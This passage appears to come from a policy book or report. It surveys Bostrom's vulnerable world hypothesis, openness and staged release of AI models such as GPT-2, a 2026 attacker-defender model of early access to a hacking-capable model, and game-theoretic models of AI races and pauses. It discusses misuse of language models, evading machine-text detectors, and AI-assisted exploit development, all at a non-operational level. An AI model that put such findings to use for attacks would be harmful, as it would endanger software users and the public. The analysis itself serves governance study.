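If anyone could destroy a city with ordinary materials, the police would have to stop every attacker beforehand, because some would not care about punishment. Bostrom illustrates what this might require with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions and continuously upload encrypted video and sound. If AI detects suspicious activity, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names to remind readers what else such a system could do.

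He claims that at $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. Covering the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost $1.08 trillion a year.

| Measure of world GDP in 2019 | Total | Per person | Share needed for the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market exchange rates | about $88 trillion | about $11,400 | 1.2% |
| Purchasing power | about $135 trillion | about $17,500 | 0.8% |

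The claim is therefore true only if one adjusts GDP for the lower prices in poorer countries. Market exchange rates are probably the better measure for cameras and servers, which countries buy on world markets, while purchasing power suits the wages of local officers. By either measure, Bostrom is roughly right about the cost for the world as a whole. But $140 is 19 percent of the yearly income of someone living on $2 a day, so rich countries would have to pay for much of the system. Bostrom also suggests that the system might save money overall by almost eliminating many kinds of crime, but he does not estimate how much.

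False alarms would probably be manageable. If the AI wrongly flagged one wearer in a thousand each day, it would produce 7.7 million false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, about 160,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them. An officer would review the average person about once every three years.

Missed attackers are a harder problem. If one person in a million, Bostrom's figure, tried once, there would be 7,700 attackers, and a system that stopped 99.9 percent of them would let about eight succeed. Those eight attacks would cause devastation if each killed a billion people, but would fall far short of it if each killed a million. If a single success could end civilization, even a system that stopped 99.99 percent of attackers would leave a more than 50 percent chance of that happening.

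Bostrom also considers cruder measures. He thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 770,000 innocent people if there were 7,700 plotters. Making only people on a watch list wear tags would be mild by comparison.

Policing is less useful against Type-2b vulnerabilities. For example, greenhouse gases take years to accumulate, so a government can fine polluters afterwards and does not need to catch them all. Bostrom's exception is a spreading mob that kills anyone who refuses to join. A government might have to stop such a mob early.

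### Global governance

Even perfect policing of citizens would not solve a Type-2a problem, because the governments in charge of the police are the ones with a reason to attack. Suppose that in a nuclear war the country that strikes first would lose 10 units and the other would lose 100. A government that waits risks losing 100, so it does better to strike as soon as it thinks the chance of an attack is above 10 percent. Its rival can make the same calculation. If both have submarines that would survive a first strike, the attacker would also lose 100, so neither gains by going first.

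Greater state control over citizens might make war worse. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. Better surveillance could make arms agreements easier to verify, but he thinks the overall effect might well be harmful unless countries have a reliable way to settle their disputes.

A strong enough global institution could forbid the dangerous act. It could order countries to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect them as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep its own arsenal in case a country cheated. It could also stop countries from leaving emissions cuts to others.

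Type-1 vulnerabilities may also require global governance. If one person could release a pathogen that kills billions, a single country without adequate policing would endanger the rest. If each of the 193 UN members had an independent 99 percent chance of putting adequate controls in place, the chance that all of them would do so would be only 14 percent. On Bostrom's argument, a country that refused these controls because its constitution protects privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists, however well governed it was otherwise.

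People have proposed such remedies before. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes a speech that the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Russell asked whether a scientific society could survive, and argued that the world had to abolish war, not just make it rare.

### Building the capacity in advance

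Bostrom argues that waiting until a vulnerability appears before creating such powerful institutions could be too late. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass murder. Governments would then have hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. International agreements are also slow, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

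The history of nuclear weapons supports Bostrom's argument about delay. Both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that they could destroy each other, yet they achieved only limited disarmament, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. Countries did, however, agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Bostrom mentions both cases, but a cheap weapon of mass destruction would give governments far less time to respond than they had in either.

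Bostrom suggests that governments could build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be dangerous even if nobody intended to turn it on. To reduce the danger, several independent bodies might have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials might be allowed to see only the information they needed. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic.

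The strength of this argument depends on the probabilities. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a Type-1 vulnerability will emerge this century, and the system would prevent 80 percent of the resulting disasters. Building it would reduce the risk of disaster by 8 percentage points. If half of those disasters would come with enough warning to build the system later, the benefit of starting now is 4 points. If permanent tyranny is as bad as devastation, the system is worth building now only if it adds less than 4 points to the risk of tyranny. If tyranny is ten times as bad, the limit is 0.4 points.

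There is good reason to treat permanent tyranny as worse than devastation in Bostrom's sense. Such devastation may kill 15 percent of humanity and still allow a recovery, whereas a worldwide tyranny that never ended would be an existential catastrophe by his definition. The case for early surveillance is therefore much stronger against weapons that could kill everyone than against those that only meet his threshold for devastation.

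### Tyranny, abuse and a single point of failure

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who know a camera is always recording them may also become duller and more cautious. A world government would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, no other country could show a better way to live. It might also be bureaucratic, remote from its citizens and short of legitimacy.

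Buterin objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He cites the World Health Organization's long delay in accepting that Covid was airborne, and the possibility that government-funded research caused the pandemic. The pandemic's origin remains disputed, but the argument does not depend on it, because other government projects have gone badly wrong, such as the Castle Bravo test. A world authority could make similar mistakes on a larger scale, with fewer outsiders able to challenge it.

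Nielsen is also wary, and mentions the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. But he is surprised at how little harm Apple, Google and the American intelligence services seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know about them. He proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would reliably detect catastrophic threats while protecting people's freedoms at least as well as today. He sees plenty of room for improvement, because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives. There is no design for such a system yet, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still lists surveillance with minimal risk of abuse as an open research question.

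A freedom tag has a further limitation for AI because it monitors people. It might catch somebody asking a model how to make a weapon, but not a model acting by itself on a distant server.

Bostrom concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance. He says this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable and that other considerations might outweigh it. He does not say whether the changes would be good overall. His argument supports only enough police power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, and enough global governance to settle the few disputes that could devastate civilization. Neither requires a world government that runs schools or sets taxes.

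However, the argument does not require those powers to be legitimate. Bostrom notes that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would satisfy the hypothesis. Trying to become that superpower could be very dangerous, because rivals would have a reason to attack before the attempt succeeded. That incentive is itself a Type-2a vulnerability.

### Narrower measures

Bostrom recommends starting with the areas where black balls seem most likely. In biology, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Governments could require background checks for staff in certain laboratories, strengthen protection for whistleblowers and fund better monitoring of disease outbreaks. Sandberg adds that companies need better ways to screen DNA orders, because comparing them with a list of known pathogens will not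 catch every dangerous order.

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption. Google, the American National Security Agency and others are trying to get resistant methods into use before anyone builds one. Sandberg expects differential development to work best in cases like this, where the threat is specific and foreseeable and the remedy acts on it directly.

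Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may protect people only temporarily. But they are much less likely to produce a tyranny, and most would be worth having even if the urn contained no black balls.

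## Withholding AI research and releasing models in stages

A developer can restrict a dangerous technology by not publishing its work, without waiting for a law or treaty. The usual reason is that the work poses an information hazard, which Bostrom defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk of harm from the spread, or possible spread, of true information.

These hazards can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or from a general idea, such as the possibility of a fission bomb. Competent physicists who hear that such a bomb is possible can work out many of the details themselves. Even repeating well-known facts can be risky, because an attacker has countless options to search through and experts who discuss their worst fears narrow the search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Clumsy secrecy can also create one, as when Margaret Thatcher tried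 to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, and it became a bestseller.

An AI model can involve all of these. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are data that anyone with suitable computers can copy and run. The method used to build it is an idea. And a developer that announces it has built something too dangerous to release draws other people's attention to that line of work.

### Openness in AI development

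Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), examines the effects of developers publishing their code and science freely. In the short run, openness lets more people use the latest methods, but its longer-run effect is less certain. A firm that cannot profit from its ideas has less reason to pay for research, but openness also prevents duplicated work and attracts talented researchers, who like to publish. Bostrom's best guess is that a laboratory speeds up progress a little by sharing its basic research openly.

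Whether faster AI progress is good depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of people die each year, so people alive today would have much to gain from an earlier superintelligence if it greatly reduced death rates. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about the risk of extinction, and faster progress leaves less time for safety work.

Bostrom is more concerned about competition. Suppose making an otherwise complete AI safe takes six more months of work. A developer with a nine-month lead can do that work and still finish first. If published algorithms have cut the lead to three months, the developer must skip the work or let a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

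Openness has mixed effects on the distribution of power. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits. But it also reduces the chance of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He thinks the lack of one could be disastrous if a future technology favours attack over defence, a worry he later developed into the vulnerable world hypothesis. Openness also doesn't always favour the weak, because if algorithms are free, the advantage goes to whoever owns the most computers.

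The table gives his assessment of each kind of openness. He says little about how some of them affect speed, so those entries follow from his general argument.

| What developers share | Speed | Competition | Power and oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science and code | Probably a little faster | Closer, with less room to pause | Spreads power, but makes global coordination harder |
| Safety methods | Faster safety work | Little effect, unless they reveal how the AI works | Lets outsiders find mistakes that insiders miss |
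| Capabilities and forecasts | Little direct effect | May intensify a race | Helps society prepare and makes nationalization easier |
| Goals and governance | Little direct effect | Eases a race if rivals expect to share the gains | Favours projects whose aims many people accept |

A developer could publish freely while advanced AI is far off and stop later. But Bostrom points out that if a developer can stop at any time, its openness is not a believable promise to share the benefits. OpenAI took roughly this course. It began with openness in its name, but its 2018 charter already predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

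### When publication helps defenders

Publishing information about a danger can also help people protect themselves against it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more. Attackers gain less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Publication helps defenders more when it tells them something new, a fix exists, and the fix can easily reach everyone who needs it.

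The attackers who gain most from published AI research are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it themselves. Which attackers these are depends on what a developer publishes. A scientific insight helps near-experts, working code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. Developers can therefore publish some parts and hold back others, or release defensive tools first, which is a small-scale form of differential technological development.

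Researchers who favoured openness in AI often borrowed their arguments from computer security. People who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait a while, and then publish what they found. This works well because a programmer can often write a complete fix within weeks and distribute it automatically over the internet. Attackers would also probably have found the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gains little.

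Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A centrifuge design helps a country build a nuclear bomb but does not help its neighbour defend against one. AI often resembles these cases more than it resembles software, because it imitates people. Criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can change quickly.

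Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps. They leave out the economic and scientific benefits, so a publication that fails their test could still be worthwhile overall. They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and argue that researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This rule is sensible if the whole field follows it, but a developer that follows it alone may give up the benefits of publishing without preventing any harm.

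### The GPT-2 experiment

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. On familiar topics it could write a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced that the company would release only a much smaller version of GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models' weights because it feared that people would use them for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that the decision might be wrong. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the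 field time to discuss what to do.

OpenAI had promised only to discuss the matter again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing progressively larger versions and studying the effects of each. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's original position. Four universities and institutes also studied the unreleased versions under legal agreements.

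| Month in 2019 | Largest version released | Share of full size | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | no score published |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from surveys that OpenAI's partners at Cornell University ran and OpenAI published with the final release. In an earlier test, a person picked out the better samples of GPT-2's news articles, and 72 percent of one group of readers found them credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, add that many readers noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

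OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. But the full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version released in May. If a developer compares each version only with the previous one, small increases can add up to a large one that it never assesses.

Detecting the text proved difficult. OpenAI's best detector recognized text from the full model with about 95 percent accuracy. If the model wrote one in a hundred posts on a website, and the detector judged 95 percent of both human and machine posts correctly, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones. This means 84 percent of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought a practical system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9 percent, which would reduce that share to 9 percent or less. Attackers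 could also make detection harder by training the model further. When Solaiman and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76 percent.

The evidence on misuse was more reassuring. Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements, and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. They attributed much of the discussion to the press coverage in February, a mild example of an attention hazard. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, however, showed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 that wrote white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda.

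This monitoring could not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing in private. It also could not show whether the delay had prevented any misuse, since there would have been the same lack of evidence if the model had been harmless.

### Did restraint by one developer matter?

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had released a full-size version. Some other developers were cautious too. Hugging Face, a language software company, decided not to publish its large model. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first shared the largest version of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, only with researchers who asked for it.

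Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained a model as large as GPT-2 and planned to publish it. After discussions with other researchers, he announced on 13 June that he would keep it private (Leahy 2019). The model turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) reports that it scored 109 on a standard test of predicting text, where lower is better and GPT-2 scored 8.6. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, but he still held it back, partly because somebody could have used it as a shortcut to a better model.

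Later in August, two master's students at Brown University released a full-size replica that performed about as well as the original on most tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training it used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students, who had no previous experience with language models, argued that many others could do the same and that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

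This sequence has the structure of a unilateralist situation. If every group that had replicated GPT-2 had a full-size version, at least seven groups, including OpenAI, could have released one. Under the earlier assumptions for five developers, at least one of seven would release a moderately harmful model about 70 percent of the time.

Nobody found strong evidence that releasing GPT-2 did harm, though, so the case doesn't show that the unilateralist's curse led anyone into a mistake. The Brown students also acted because they thought holding the model back was futile, not simply because they were more optimistic than everyone else about its effects. If enough capable groups believe that withholding is futile, one of them will act on that belief and make it true, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the argument.

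OpenAI's restraint delayed a public full-size model by about six months, rather than the nine in its own schedule, because the Brown release came in August. Leahy's restraint prevented very little, since his model was weak and a strong one appeared about two months later. One developer's caution delays access only until another capable group publishes, and the number of capable groups grows as costs fall. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how anyone could by then retrain the smallest version for about $20.

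### Criticisms of staged release

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that the academic reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was largely negative. Critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. The company's motives are hard to establish, but the publicity had a drawback, since it prompted some of the talk of misuse. A developer could avoid that by withholding a model quietly, but then other researchers could not debate the decision or learn from it.

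Secrecy also makes a model harder to check. The Brown students repeatedly failed to get details from OpenAI, so they had to guess how it had cleaned its data. The dataset they built as a substitute was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). OpenAI's research partnerships partly addressed the problem, but the company chose the partners, and partners chosen this way may hesitate to publish unflattering results for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access. That would make the research more independent, though each additional partner could be a source of leaks.

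Withholding a model could also set a bad precedent. A company that withholds a model for safety also withholds it from competitors, so it can easily present commercial secrecy as caution. If the model later proves harmless, people may also take the next warning less seriously. Defences of withholding, such as The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that developers would have to start considering misuse at some point if AI was going to become more powerful. OpenAI made a similar argument for practising early, and it finished its staged release even though others had already published larger models. Jack Clark, who had worked at OpenAI when it trained GPT-2, later compared the problem to trading in a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

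A staged release can also fail because someone leaks the model. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a website before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

### Release decisions in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic staged a release by type of user instead of by model size. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

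Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that sets capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards or must be withheld. Landolt and colleagues point out that these frameworks cover whether to release a model, but not how to release one that passes and could still help attackers. Mythos Preview was useful to both attackers and defenders, and the UK AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion.

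Landolt and colleagues argue that the best policy for models with hacking ability is to give defenders a head start. They model the decision as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory first chooses how many weeks the defender alone will have the new model. The defender must then find a software flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or can work backwards from the patch once it ships. The defender and attacker each attempt one step a week, and the AI model each one has determines its chance of success.

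The average number of weeks a step takes is one divided by its weekly chance of success. With Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 31 percent chance each week of finding the flaw and, after finding it, a 26 percent chance each week of writing the exploit. The two steps together take an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or 7.1 weeks. The table applies the same calculation to each policy. It covers a single flaw and leaves out attackers who work backwards from a patch.

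| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Nobody (both sides use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The defender finishes first only when it has the better model. Giving everyone better AI speeds up both sides, but the attacker still has fewer steps to complete than the defender. In the full game with two flaws, the laboratory does best by giving defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. Compared with immediate public release, this reduces attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per week. It also prevents damage equal to about three and a half weeks of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw.

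These figures depend on a lot of guesswork. To estimate the weekly chances, Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts who studied benchmark results. When they varied the estimates within the simulated experts' range of disagreement, early access for defenders remained the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of cases. The best length for the head start is much less certain, because it depends on the cost of delay to the laboratory. They could not measure that cost, so they chose a value for which the best delay was neither zero nor the maximum. They also assume that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and that the attacker wants only to do damage.

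The nine weeks for installing a patch is a software industry average that Landolt and colleagues have not checked against any particular rollout. The argument for early access is weaker in biology, where defenders may have no equivalent of a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against.

Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work, but it could determine how long a head start lasts. The best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed ones. If somebody releases the weights of a model as capable as Mythos Preview within twenty-four weeks (about five and a half months), attackers will have it too, however carefully Anthropic chooses its partners.

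## Races between developers and pledges to cooperate

A race dynamic is a competition in which developers give up safety to finish first. Bostrom uses it as his real-world case of a Type-2a vulnerability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a model of how much safety competing teams would give up, and later models build on it.

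### The model

Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

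Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.1, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.9, its score is 0.6, and B can beat it by choosing a level just under 0.5. Winning that way is worth about 0.5 to B, while letting A win is worth 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5). B therefore cuts its safety, and A has to cut its own to stay ahead. This stops when A reaches 0.8, because B would then need a level just under 0.4 to win, and winning that way is worth no more to B than letting A win (0.8 × 0.5). A therefore wins, with a 20 percent risk of disaster.

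In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. It stops competing when s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives

s = Δ / e

The leader takes full precautions if its lead, Δ, is at least as large as the enmity between the teams, e. In the example, enmity of 1 would halve A's safety level to 0.4 and raise the risk to 60 percent. The risk depends on how close the runner-up is and how much the teams dislike losing to each other, so two equally capable teams would take no precautions, even if both were brilliant.

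### Rivals, enmity and information

The table gives the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have, with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

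More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, but ignorance about capability, surprisingly, makes it safer. If two teams know nothing about either team's capability, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety level from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55 percent, but its chance of winning without a disaster would fall from 50 to 49 percent, so the cut isn't worthwhile. However, a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind can't take many precautions without risking its lead.

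The risk can rise or fall when teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is 10, two teams with full enmity face a 1.3 percent risk if each knows only its own capability, because the winner takes risks only if both teams happen to be weak. The risk is 9.7 percent if they know each other's capabilities too, because the winner then takes risks whenever the teams are close. But when μ and enmity are both 0.5, sharing this information lowers the risk from 78 to 67 percent.

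Adding teams can also lower the risk instead of raising it. If μ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because a larger group is less likely to have a weak winner.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied races in which the team with the lower score sometimes wins. They found that learning about rivals can lead teams to cut precautions if they discover they are close, or to keep them if they discover they are far apart. Overall, they found public information less risky than private information, except where a small lead almost guarantees victory. The original result is therefore a poor general argument for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

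The teams in these models already know how much risk they are taking, so the models don't cover the effect of new information about the danger. A real developer might become much more careful if it learned that its system was more dangerous than it had thought. Warning others is more complicated, because rivals who hear that an AI system is alarmingly capable also learn what they could build. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) is about warnings that speed up the competition.

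### One winner, and safety that costs speed

The model assumes a single prize, but real AI companies sell a succession of products. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that earn profits continuously, with each earning more when its own technology improves and less when its rivals' does. More advanced technology also raises the chance of a disaster that hits all of them. If this danger is large compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the others stop. When firms can't observe one another reliably, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that a rival will give up first. The race therefore persists when a stream of profits replaces the single prize, and monitoring becomes more important.

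The assumption that safety always slows developers down is easier to dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued for a "race to the top", in which careful companies attract better staff and customers, and competitors copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in those practices.

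In the model, halving how much safety slows a team down has the same effect as doubling μ. With two teams, full enmity and public information, it would lower the risk from 42 to 23 percent. This large improvement probably applies best to precautions that customers notice, such as reliability, since a six-month delay to study an AI system's motives would still slow a developer by six months.

In the model, the trailing team takes more risks than the leader. In the worked example with enmity of 0.5, the trailing team, B, settles at a safety level of 0.4 and the leader, A, at 0.8. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found the same tendency in an experiment.

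### When pausing serves a state's own interest

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. That assumption is hard to defend if the disaster could kill everyone, including the team that caused it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops it and argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. Critics of a moratorium usually argue that racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does.

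In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, while pausing carries none but makes winning less likely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. The parameter σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is low, a small lead almost determines who wins.

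If two equally capable states both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 percent, and its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6, so a state that expects a catastrophe to be that bad does better to pause if its rival pauses. Pausing while the rival races is much less attractive, because it leaves the state with an 18 percent chance of winning and most of the risk. It is better than racing only if C exceeds about 8.9.

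Different combinations of these thresholds produce four strategic "worlds". The examples use the same values of W and σ.

| World | Stable outcome | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption | Both race | Equal states, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Equal states, C between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal states, C above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | A capability gap of 0.2, C between 1.4 and 3.6 |

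A credible promise can change the outcome in the Trust world, because each state wants to pause as long as the other does, but in the Preemption world a promise achieves nothing without enforcement. Pausing becomes more attractive as uncertainty about the technology (σ) grows. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2.

The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 percent, but that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The choice of figure has an odd effect on the results, which the next table shows for equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

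| Risk from racing | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | C above 2.9 | C above 5.2 |
| 15% | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 30% | C above 0.6 | C above 21.3 |

In the model, a more dangerous race makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but pausing alone harder to justify. This happens because the model uses one number for both risk and speed, so a state that takes twice the risk also gets twice the boost in speed. But real precautions vary widely in how much delay they cause.

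The "moratorium" in the model is also milder than the word suggests, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so without risk. The argument therefore supports going slowly enough to solve the safety problem, on the assumption that going slowly will solve it. It applies less to an indefinite ban, under which nobody would get the prize.

Roussel and colleagues think the world is moving towards the conditions for a pause, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of growing concern, but they do not show how a government in a close race would weigh a catastrophe against losing. Roussel and colleagues concede that competition still dominates geopolitics.

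### Remedies from around 2019

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said it was concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions.

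In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, OpenAI's promise to withdraw in favor of a safety-conscious leader reduces the number of teams, and how much this helps depends on which team withdraws. With five teams, full enmity and public information, the risk is 67 percent. Removing one team at random lowers it to 61 percent. Removing the runner-up lowers it to 38 percent, because the leader then only has to stay ahead of the team in third place. The promise would therefore have been most valuable when OpenAI was a close second. But OpenAI would also have been most tempted then to conclude that the leader was not safety-conscious enough, and it named no outside judge to decide that question.

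*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* identifies five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate:

- high trust: each expects the others to cooperate
- shared upside: all gain a lot if everyone is careful
- low exposure: being careful alone costs little
- low advantage: rushing while others are careful gains little
- shared downside: all lose a lot if everyone rushes

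Suppose two developers each get 4 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 5 and the careful one gets 0. Rushing is then better by 1 whatever the other does, so trust makes no difference unless the payoffs change. If rushing alone were worth 3 instead of 5, a developer should be careful whenever it thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful. If rushing together were also worth only 0.5, that threshold would fall to a one-in-three chance.

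The paper recommends correcting mistaken beliefs about these payoffs, such as that developers can safely ignore security risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. This requires few resources and is worth doing, but it won't help if the developers correctly believe that the winner will take most of the market.

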